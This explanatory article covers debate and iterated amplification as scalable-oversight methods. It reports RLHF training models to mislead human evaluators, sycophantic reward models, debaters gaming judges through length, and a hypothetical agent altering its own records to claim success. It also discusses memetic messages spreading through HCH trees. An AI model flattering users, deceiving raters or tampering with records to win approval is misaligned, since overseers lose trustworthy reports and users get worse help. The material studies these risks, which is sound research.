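# Debate and iterated amplification as definitions of helpfulness

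## Why use debate or amplification instead of human ratings?

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. In debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who won. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI, and the AI then learns to give those answers itself. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. They wanted something better than the usual way of teaching an AI what people want, which is to have people rate its answers.

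### How ratings train an assistant

The rating method goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start from a language model that already writes fluent text. They show people two of its answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to a large set of such choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers adjust it until the differences between its numbers predict the choices people made. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual version, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ on prompt x is

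P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance.

In the last step the developers train the assistant to write answers that earn a high reward, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model they started with. If this training worked perfectly, the assistant would give each answer with a probability proportional to

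π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the original model's probability for that answer and β measures how hard the training pushes. Answers with a high reward gain ground at the expense of the rest, and so does any trait that tends to accompany a high reward. For gentle training, Shapira and colleagues show, the frequency of a trait changes by about β times the covariance between the trait and the reward. The trait could be accuracy. It could equally be flattery, and the formula treats the two alike.

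For many tasks, relying on human ratings does little harm because people can recognise a good result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may be unable to steer the robot through the backflip but can tell whether it happened. Relying on ratings becomes a problem when a person can neither do the task nor recognise success.

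### Where ratings go wrong

Human raters can't always tell whether an answer is good. A change to a large codebase may look fine but break something in a file the rater never opened. A research report may rest on papers that would take a week to read. The effects of career advice may not appear until years after the rating. The rater still has to choose, so the reward goes to answers that look good because they are clear, sound confident, or agree with what the rater already thought.

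Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described tasks of this kind as "beyond human scale", with examples including economic policy and the security of large computer networks. They also warned about using user satisfaction as the obvious substitute. It is easy to measure and may track long-term benefit fairly well, but an AI trained heavily to maximize it may learn to make things look better than they are or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

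Raters slip even where a check is possible. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes from LMArena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two AIs. In the mathematics cases where only one of the two answers was right, users picked it as the winner 74% of the time. (Two AI models did the marking, and the analysis kept only cases where they agreed.)

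Reward models learn such habits. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a mistaken guess at the answer. For each prompt they produced 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake received the higher average reward. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the selected answer agreed with the mistake more often on these prompts and corrected it more often on the rest. The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, but 30 to 40% is a poor result on a fairly easy test, since the questions were factual and had known answers.

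Training a model on human approval can also make raters worse at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made a model's answers more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. After RLHF, the rate at which evaluators misjudged the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, under a reward built for that task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

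Human ratings can be unreliable even when the raters are experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid test claims whose accuracy they already knew among the others, and the specialists classified 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so the figure does not apply to an ordinary mix of claims. But the specialists had reason to be careful, because they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

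Human ratings depend on what raters can see and what they know. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI systems that search the web, found that users favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers with access to the cited sources preferred fewer citations, drawn from a wider range of sources. The two groups answered different kinds of question, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that rating conditions cause some of the problem and that better conditions might fix it.

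Advice is harder to fix this way because the evidence of whether it helped does not yet exist when people rate it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, found that 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, and that doing so did not improve their well-being. People may even prefer advice that is worse for them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-flattering AI's. Users also came away less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, according to Stanford's report on the work when *Science* published it (2026).

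One remedy is to have people rate advice after seeing its consequences, either real or simulated. *RLHS* (2025) trained an assistant for an online marketplace on immediate feedback, and satisfaction rose while the real value to the customer fell below zero. When raters first saw a simulation of the advice's consequences, value and satisfaction both rose. This works if somebody can simulate the consequences. Debate and amplification instead give evaluators more help when they judge.

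The *DeepFact* study gives some reason to expect that help makes human raters more accurate. In its second task, AI verifiers disputed existing labels and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided each dispute, much as a judge does in a debate. Over four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. However, the verifiers also grew stronger from round to round, and unlike debaters, they had not been trained to win.

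### One round of debate

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two AIs, Alice and Bob, both receive the question. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. When neither has anything to add that would change the outcome, the judge, who may be a person or another AI, decides who gave the most useful true information.

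The judge's verdict sets each debater's reward. In the simplest scoring, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. One AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, and an AI judge votes eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, its defender gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Under both schemes, one side can gain only what the other loses. Over many debates, training adjusts both debaters towards whatever earned them reward. After training, the debate can be dropped, so a user who asks about holidays gets only the opening answer.

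Such training aims at the outcome reached when both sides play the game well. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations correctly and the debate stops after the two opening answers. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. At equilibrium, Alice therefore opens with the best destination. The winning answer is the one the judge accepts when both debaters play as well as they can.

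Longer debates work the same way, with objections instead of destinations. The full case for Alaska is a tree of points and replies far too big for anyone to read. The judge sees a single path through it, chosen by two opponents who each had a strong incentive to find the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues expect both debaters at equilibrium to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They proved that, with an idealised judge, such debates can settle far harder questions than the judge could alone. With real judges, whether debate works depends on what they call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question to be settled by experiment.

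In the travel debate, the best destination is the one this particular judge ranks highest after hearing the strongest objections.

### One round of amplification

In amplification, which has no opponents, a person answers the same holiday question with help from several copies of an AI that is still in training. The person first divides the question into sub-questions, a step called decomposition. These ask which places are warm in February, how long a passport takes, and what a week in each place would cost. A copy of the AI answers each one. The person weighs the answers and chooses Hawaii, which is warm and doesn't require a passport for an American.

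The person and the copies of the AI together form the amplified overseer. The developers then train the AI to produce the overseer's answers directly, without sub-questions. This step, called distillation, teaches one fast model to do what the slower group did. In the first rounds the copies give nonsense answers, so the person in effect works alone. Each new round starts with the improved model, so the person can hand over slightly harder sub-questions and reach slightly better answers, which the model then learns from. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The idealised form of such a team, a tree of humans who can each pass sub-questions to further humans, is called HCH. The researchers trained their model to predict the overseer's answers, but expected that in many important applications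 the overseer would supply a reward instead.

In amplification, the standard for a good answer comes only from how the person chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, which involves value judgements as well as facts. If the person never asks whether the traveller wants rest or adventure, no later step is guaranteed to raise the question. In debate, an opponent can gain by raising it if the judge would care. But a debater who answers a sub-question has a case to defend, unlike a copy in amplification.

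### Who proposed them, and who works on them now

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers, with Geoffrey Irving on debate and Buck Shlegeris on amplification. Language models at the time could not hold a serious argument, and the first experiments used no human overseers. In the debate experiment, two AIs each tried to convince an image classifier which handwritten digit an image showed, when the classifier could see only a few of its pixels. The amplification experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, and a hand-coded program took the place of the human overseer.

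Researchers now treat debate and amplification as forms of scalable oversight, the attempt to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues train language models through debate, with some success in keeping a weak judge accurate, and they discuss three other debate studies from 2026. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, calls the amplification of human supervision the central challenge of alignment. The obstacles it lists include limited attention, limited expertise, biased judgement and contested values. An assistant or an opponent might help with the first two, but it is less clear that more argument would help with the others.

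*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) accepts that human approval does not show correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise, but argues that debate may fail on those tasks too, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten findings that share one hidden mistake can look like ten independent reasons to accept a conclusion.

Even if the training worked perfectly, the behaviour it rewards might still differ from genuine helpfulness. A rating, a debate verdict and an amplified overseer's answer are all judgements made at a particular moment, and the training treats them as the measure of success. The training target is therefore whatever behaviour would earn the highest reward. Genuine helpfulness is assistance that serves the user's considered aims and interests, including effects that no evaluator sees. The traveller, for example, learns whether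 Hawaii was a good idea only after the reward has been given. Debate and amplification may well produce more accurate judgements than quick ratings do, but those judgements could still miss some of what makes assistance helpful.

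## Does debate measure the right answer or define it?

Researchers who work on debate describe the judge's verdict in two ways. Sometimes they treat it as evidence about an answer that is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks. On the evidence reading, debate produces better labels than a rater could alone. At other times they treat it as what the debaters learn to win. On the definition reading, the AI's new target is whatever answer the judge accepts after hearing the objections. The AI should behave the same way under both readings as long as the judge is right.

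### The verdict as evidence

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't assess the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the stronger player. In the same way, one line of argument between two strong debaters is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, applies this reasoning to the holiday debate. If Bali wins an exchange about passports, and the losing debater was good at predicting which objections would work, then Bali would probably have won any other exchange too, and so is probably the right answer. The step from one debate to all possible debates depends on the debaters' skill, and the step from there to the right answer depends on the judge. Both steps assume that there is a right answer to find. The paper makes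 this assumption explicit, stating that the right answer "exists as a meaningful concept" even where people cannot give it.

More recent work describes the aim in similar terms. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the goal is "to provide an accurate training signal" on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A debate protocol (the rules and rewards of the game) succeeds if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic and any later turns serve "to ensure an accurate training signal only". Calling the signal accurate implies that there is a right answer, independent of the debate, for it to match.

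### The verdict as the target

The case that debate defines the right answer starts with how debaters are rewarded in training. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on mathematics problems. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate tasks for which nobody has the answers. The debaters' rewards depended on the judge's votes, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length.

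*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as a search for the right answer, but it also describes the debaters as "trained only to win the game", with no reason to care about truth apart from the human's judgements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters who could both win might agree on a consistent set of lies.

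In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute described the problem as a lack of sufficient objectives for supervising tasks without existing human labels. If debate supplies such an objective, it gives developers a new target to train towards, not just better labels for one they already had.

Both readings can be true of the same training run. The designers can intend the verdict as evidence of the right answer, choose the rules with that in mind, and be largely right about its accuracy. But training uses only the verdict, so it can only make the model better at winning verdicts.

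### When a falsehood wins

The two readings differ when the judge accepts a false answer even after the opponent's best objection. The designers would call this an error, but training would not correct it. The debater who gave the false answer receives the full reward and would lose by switching to the truth, and the opponent can't gain by objecting differently. This is an equilibrium, so more training only makes the debater give the false answer more consistently.

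Earlier in training, an opponent may discover an objection that the judge understands, and the falsehood then stops winning. This is debate's main advantage over a single AI trying to please a judge. The test applies only to falsehoods that survive every objection available to the opponent.

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, a judge shown six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When Irving and colleagues had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing the pixels, with a search algorithm finding strong moves for both, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. On the other 11.1%, some lie beat the truth. It was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were responsible, because debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. An honest debater was therefore not allowed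 to disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke.

The researchers had assigned the honest and lying roles in advance. If the debaters had been free to choose, a debater aiming to win would have had good reason to label those 4s as 9s. People could see the mistake because they had the correct labels, and they could have fixed it by changing the rules.

Corrections of this kind come from outside the training. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to reward. These wins counted as successes for the critic, but the researchers limited the length of its criticisms. They expect people to keep designing the rules, auditing the results and revising the protocol.

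An audit needs a way to find the truth without relying on the judge, but debate is meant for questions where no such way exists. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that if developers had another source of truth, they could train on it directly. Experiments therefore use questions whose answers the experimenters know, so the evidence reading is easiest to confirm on questions where debate is least needed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training tends to leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is a reason to expect audits to miss them.

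### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. These distinctions are useful for sorting the claims people make for debate.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. Equal shares are fair, and the person cutting the cake will make the shares equal if they have to take the last piece. The standard for the right result doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls adds that this assumes the person can cut evenly and wants as large a piece as possible.

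The mathematical results about debate come close to this. They specify a correct answer and show that, under stated assumptions, good play leads to it on all or almost all questions. As with the cake, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The correct answer in these proofs is also built from human judgements, so it is a less independent standard than it may appear.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant only if he or she committed the offence, but no set of rules guarantees this. The court may convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. Experimental claims about debate also fall into this category, because the experiments measure how often verdicts match known answers.

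The trial also shows how both readings can hold at once. A court tries to find the truth, and the verdict is its best evidence of it. But the verdict also determines whether someone goes to prison, and a defence lawyer works to win it. Kenton and colleagues likewise want their critic to argue as hard as a motivated defence attorney would. They accept that the critic may lie, since they keep only the other debater's opening answer.

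Rawls's third kind, pure procedural justice, has no independent standard for a fair outcome. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of the money is fair because fair betting produced it. The corresponding claim for debate would be that an answer is right because it won a fair debate, which is related to theories that define truth by agreement. The definition reading doesn't require this claim. On that reading, the verdict determines what the model learns, and it can do so even when it is plainly wrong.

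Pure procedural justice would be a poor fit for a trained assistant in any case. Rawls insists that the procedure must actually take place, since almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets. A trained assistant answers its user without holding a debate, so at best its answer is one that would have won a debate.

### What would count as helpful?

The independent standard for advice is genuine helpfulness, which is harder to define than the standard for the mathematics problems, the correct solution. Dale and Saad observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that many technical proposals aim at "human preferences" but leave the meaning of the phrase to intuition. Some of the apparent agreement about the goal is therefore only agreement about wording.

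On one account, advice is helpful if following it makes the person's life go better. Another account judges advice by the person's informed preferences, meaning what they would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes the second approach. It proposes defining alignment by the answer a person would give if they had help avoiding biases, access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they needed. Such a person's judgements would have settled into what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

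The accounts can disagree. Someone who knows how often restaurants fail may still want to open one. Good help with the plan serves that informed preference, but the person may be worse off for it if the restaurant closes within a year. Genuine helpfulness, as defined earlier, draws on both accounts because it depends on the user's considered aims and on effects that no evaluator sees.

Debate fits the informed-preference account more naturally. It gives judges facts and objections they would otherwise lack, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents it as a way to approximate reflective equilibrium. Outcomes enter a debate only as predictions. But informed preferences may not be fully definite either. The paper cites Sugden's objection that people are not perfectly rational agents trapped inside error-prone shells. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not reveal one set of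 true preferences. According to the paper, people are also likely to keep disagreeing about values after reflection.

### Three gaps between training and helpfulness

Four answers to the same question can all differ: the trained model's answer, the answer that would win between the best possible debaters, the answer a person would reach by checking everything, and the answer that is true or would help. Debate is a shortcut to the third answer, which comes from the full judgement procedure, written M(H), in which a human answers every small question that bears on the large one.

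The training gap is the difference between the trained model's behaviour and equilibrium behaviour. The protocol gap is the difference between the winning answer and the result of the full judgement procedure. The judgement gap is the difference between that result and what is true or helpful. These names are specific to this reference.

The nearest source is a comment in which Geoffrey Irving treats debate and amplification as ways to speed up a very large computation. He divides their safety into two questions: whether the computation would be safe without the speed-up, even if slightly disturbed, and whether training for debate produces one of those safe versions. The first question corresponds roughly to the judgement gap, and the second covers the other two gaps together.

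Irving warns that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, however good the training is. He thinks a well-designed protocol might make up for some human errors, so the gaps are not entirely separate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a version of debate in which, given unlimited computing power, the first debater can win only with an argument that holds up even if a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. A reader asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Researchers can estimate it on questions with known answers, but must then assume that people err about as often on the rest.

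### Which heating system?

Suppose a household asks an AI trained through debate whether to install a heat pump or a gas boiler. Either would last fifteen years, and the household won't know which was better until the end of that time. The AI recommends the boiler, but the heat pump would have kept the house just as warm for less money.

The cause could be a training gap. The heat pump would win a debate between ideal debaters, because one of them would point out that the house has new insulation. But the model saw few such houses in training and never learned to take the insulation into account. More training or a more capable model might fix the problem.

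Alternatively, the training worked and the boiler really is the winning answer. The case for it rests on estimated bills for 180 months, and several of the estimates are too low. Neither debater can work out which ones, so the opponent can't point to a specific mistake and the judge accepts the total. A person who checked all 180 would have found the mistakes and chosen the heat pump. This is a protocol gap, and more training under the same rules would not close it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol for arguments of this kind, in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

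In a judgement gap, the person checks all 180 estimates and still chooses the boiler. Every estimate assumes gas prices will rise slowly, and the person believes this too. In the sixth year the price doubles. If there were good reasons to expect the increase, the advice was unhelpful on either account of helpfulness. If nobody could have foreseen it, the advice turned out badly but still matched what a well-informed household would have wanted at the time.

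The gaps can also cancel out. A model with a crude tendency to recommend heat pumps would have given this household the better answer, even though the judge would have rewarded the boiler. So lower bills over fifteen years would not show that the training, the protocol or the judge had worked.

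## What would a recursively assisted human approve?

Debate aims at the answer that survives objections, while iterated amplification aims at the answer a person would give, or approve, with help from assistants who had the same kind of help. This definition refers to itself, so it picks out a single answer only under certain conditions. Even then, researchers disagree about whether that answer would be helpful.

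### From one assisted person to a tree

We can treat a model A as a rule that gives an answer to every question. Amplification turns A into a slower and, we hope, better rule, Amp(H, A), which gives the answers that a person H gives after consulting copies of A. Training moves A towards Amp(H, A), which improves as A does.

Suppose each round of training works perfectly, so that the new model exactly matches the old model's amplified overseer. Starting from a model A₀ that gives only nonsense, the rounds produce

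A₁ = Amp(H, A₀), A₂ = Amp(H, A₁), A₃ = Amp(H, A₂), …

A₁ answers as H would alone, because the initial model's answers are nonsense and don't help H. A₂ answers as H would with assistants who are each as good as H alone. A₃ answers as H would with assistants who have assistants of their own. After n rounds, the model answers as a tree of people n levels deep would. Nobody has to assemble that tree, because each answer used in training needs only one person and a few calls to the current model.

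If the process settles down, another round changes nothing, and A = Amp(H, A). Mathematicians call such an A a fixed point. Replacing the A on the right with Amp(H, A), over and over, gives

A = Amp(H, Amp(H, Amp(H, …))),

which describes a person who consults people who consult people, without end. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, named this process HCH. He thought it had plenty of problems but knew no better way to specify precisely what he called "a human's enlightened judgment".

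Real training only approximates HCH because distillation introduces errors. According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a model trained to imitate its amplified overseer would reach HCH only with infinite data, size and training time.

### When the definition gives no single answer

There may be no fixed point, or more than one. If H passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, the equation reduces to A(Q) = A(Q), which any answer satisfies, and training leaves the nonsense from A₀ unchanged. If H instead reversed every yes or no, the model's answer would flip each round and never reach a fixed point.

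A commenter on Christiano's post described a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Once every copy returns it, the equation holds. Christiano agreed that the definition can have a class of solutions. He wrote that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

Another commenter suggested that H should only ask sub-questions that are smaller than the question being answered, on some scale that cannot go down forever. This makes the answer unique, as long as H always responds the same way to the same information. Suppose two fixed points differed on some questions, and take the smallest of these. H's sub-questions are all smaller, so they have the same answers under both fixed points. H then sees the same information in both cases and must give the same answer, which contradicts the assumption.

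A limit on depth also works. People at the bottom answer alone, and their answers settle everything above them.

### How large is the tree?

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by an organisation that studied such schemes, gives each person fifteen minutes. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and there are three levels below the top, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people.

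At fifteen minutes each, they do about 278 hours of work, or roughly seven weeks of a full-time job. If everyone on a level worked at the same time, the answer would take about an hour. Nine in ten of them are on the bottom level and have no help.

One reader asked Christiano what ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and ten questions. Each extra level multiplies the total by about ten, so that tree has 1,111,111,111 people and does about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could refer to material without copying it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

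The exchange shows why a time limit differs from a depth limit. A deeper tree can handle a question with more parts, but it isn't clear that it can handle an idea that takes one person a month to understand. Ought partly addresses this with pointers, which are labels for material a person has not read. Pointers let someone help sort a list of a million items without seeing the whole list, but they can't replace an understanding of a subject like calculus.

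The procedure must also specify whether the fifteen minutes keep running while helpers work. If they do, the whole tree has to finish within the top person's time. If the clock stops, that person gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a different worker take over after each reply, using the previous worker's notes, so anything that worker understood but did not write down is lost.

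HCH is a family of targets, because someone has to choose the person, the time limit, the number of sub-questions and the depth. Different choices can produce different answers to the same user.

### Letting the helpers talk

In basic HCH, a helper receives one question and returns one answer. If the answer is unclear, the person who asked can only start again with a new helper. In strong HCH, a person can send follow-up messages to the same helper and put one helper in touch with another.

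Suppose a helper reports that one design for a city's transit system would serve disabled passengers badly. In strong HCH, the person can ask which stations are the problem, and then ask the helper who estimated the costs how much it would cost to add lifts there. In basic HCH, the person would have had to foresee both questions.

As Ought describes it, a person can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently. Real people can't return to an earlier mental state, so a practical version would again use new workers who read the notes.

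With pointers and helpers who have their own helpers, the system can in principle perform any computation. Each person could carry out a single step of a computer program, changing one symbol according to a rule. Together, they could run a program that none of them understands, and much of the criticism of HCH is based on this possibility.

### Imitation, approval of answers and approval of actions

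Discussions of amplification often conflate three things a model could learn. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two transit designs. A model trained by imitation writes the report that the assisted person would write. A model trained for approval writes the report that the assisted person would rate most highly. An approval-directed agent might run the planning project itself, choosing each step, such as ordering a survey, by how highly the assisted person would rate that step.

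A model trained to imitate the tree can only write reports the tree could have produced, while one trained for approval can find a better report that nobody in the tree would have thought of, as long as the people in the tree can recognise its quality. Christiano suspected that training for approval could make full use of the underlying AI's abilities and that imitation probably could not.

But a search for highly rated answers can also find ones that the rater rates highly by mistake. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The AI supplies one that works but also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A rater can easily check that the program solves the cube, but would struggle to check that it does nothing else. An exact imitation of a trustworthy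 programmer would avoid the problem, because it would write only what the programmer would have written.

In his replies to Yudkowsky's objections, Christiano agreed about exact imitation but considered it unrealistic. He wanted an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can see enough of the agent's reasoning to notice harmful side effects. An imitation that merely fools people isn't enough because, as Yudkowsky notes, it could contain anything they fail to detect. The choice between imitation and approval therefore matters less in practice than in theory, because a poor imitation loses much of the safety that made imitation attractive.

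Christiano had earlier proposed using human approval to choose single actions. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action a human, Hugh, would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Arthur estimates these ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate every action. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, and a brilliant move that Hugh cannot appreciate gets a low rating. The weaker of the two therefore limits the quality of the decisions. Amplification is meant to raise Hugh's limit by giving him assistants.

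The same limit offers some protection. Suppose an agent could alter its own records today and use them next week to claim success. Ordinary reinforcement learning may reward the whole sequence, because the later success counts in favour of the earlier step. MONA, a recent method, optimises one step at a time and relies on the overseer's approval to take the future into account. A guest on AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, explains that under MONA the future reward does not encourage the current action. If the overseer can't see how the scheme would work, by default nothing rewards its first step.

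This protects against schemes that need several steps to succeed, but does much less against a single action that deceives the overseer immediately. The protection also weakens if the overseer approves actions because similar ones turned out well before, since past outcomes then shape the reward again. Users may also miss out on good plans that the overseer cannot follow, because those go unrewarded along with the bad ones.

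### Why HCH might be helpful

The case for HCH rests on three premises:

- The person at each point in the tree means well and can answer small questions competently.
- Hard questions divide into small ones.
- Combining the answers preserves both the good intentions and the competence.

Given these, the argument works upwards from the bottom of the tree. The people at the bottom answer small questions well, and the people above them combine those answers well. The same reasoning applies at every level, so the final answer is good too. Christiano presented this outcome as a hope, and only for a human who is "suitably prudent and wise".

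### Is the person good enough?

Hubinger expects the safety of HCH to depend heavily on which humans are in the tree and what rules they follow. If the humans are careless, the tree's answers will be careless too. But Christiano acknowledged that the more cautious the human is, the less the system can do. Someone who refuses to use any answer they can't verify will rarely mislead a user, but won't be much help with a hard question.

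Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation made of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he objects that the practical scheme offers something much weaker. Each simulated person gets only a day, because training needs many examples and people can't supply enough of them if each one takes a month. As he understood the plan, the early agents would also be less intelligent than an average human. He doubts that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

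Christiano replies that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. This assumes that enough rounds of short, assisted thought can produce such answers, so it depends heavily on whether the work can be divided.

A person who gives sensible advice to a friend may behave differently as one of a billion workers handling fragments of questions from strangers. An imitation of that person has to preserve their good intentions and judgement under those unusual conditions too.

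### Can people divide hard questions?

Some hard questions divide naturally into easier ones. A mathematician may not know how to prove a conjecture but may see that it would follow from three simpler results. Three helpers can look for proofs of those results, dividing them again if necessary. The mathematician then needs to check only that the three results together imply the conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues argue that dividing the work among copies doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do 10% better than one, the amplified answer is still worth learning from, and the next round can build on it. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and copies trained only to solve the given problem should have neither. This second point is a good reply to someone who thinks of HCH as an ordinary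 bureaucracy.

It is less convincing when the difficulty is in seeing how the parts interact. In the transit example, helpers might separately study cost, usefulness and risk. Perhaps the trams would run late because two schools finish at the same time, and the cheapest solution is for one school to change its hours. A person who knew the whole project might notice this, but a helper estimating the cost of more trams has no reason to mention it. Even a helper who shares the project's goals doesn't know that the information would be useful to anyone.

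Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about curvature. He imagines agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it, but don't live long enough to understand calculus. He asks how any number of them could invent the method without blindly executing a larger program that contains the real reasoning. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough to use in an engineering design.

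Christiano answered that experiments were the way to settle the question, but on simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018. Both of them thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided. Experiments with people and with models are directly relevant to that, as is the way a question is framed. The argument alone gives some reason for confidence about proofs and long documents, and rather less about problems that require a new concept.

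### Does the whole keep the qualities of its parts?

Even if every part works well, the combination may not. Yudkowsky makes this point with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person in a room who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky takes the example to show that a whole can have abilities its parts lack. If the room orders from a restaurant, the person inside can't make the order reflect their own taste. In the same way, kind people who each perform one step of a program have no influence over what the program does. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

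Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for something other than what people want. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the scheme would then be "back to square one".

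The third premise should therefore be narrower than it first appears. People in the tree must not run procedures whose results they can't judge. This rule seems reasonable for a person with a small question, but it makes the tree less capable if the hardest problems require such procedures.

Harmful ideas could also spread through the tree without anyone setting up a search. Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation in HCH would come from its humans and none from what he calls memetic selection, in which ideas spread because they are good at spreading. Suppose a helper near the bottom ignores the assigned question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message sounds important, the next person passes it upward. If one person in a million in the ten-level tree wrote such a message, there would be about 1,100 of them. Even if everyone meant well, the people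 above would tend to pass on the most compelling messages, whether or not they were true.

Ordinary mistakes accumulate too. Suppose each of the 1,111 people in the smaller tree has a 1% chance of making a serious error, independently of the others. The chance that nobody makes one is 0.99¹¹¹¹, or about 1 in 70,000. Many errors would not affect the final answer, but the tree needs some way to catch those that do. If three people answer a question and the majority wins, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%. That calculation also assumes independent mistakes, but copies of the same person are likely to make the same ones.

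Ought considers letting people inspect the whole tree as data, to look for failures no single worker would notice. But the inspectors also work in short sessions and see only a little at a time. If dividing the work caused the failure, their inspection may miss it for the same reason.

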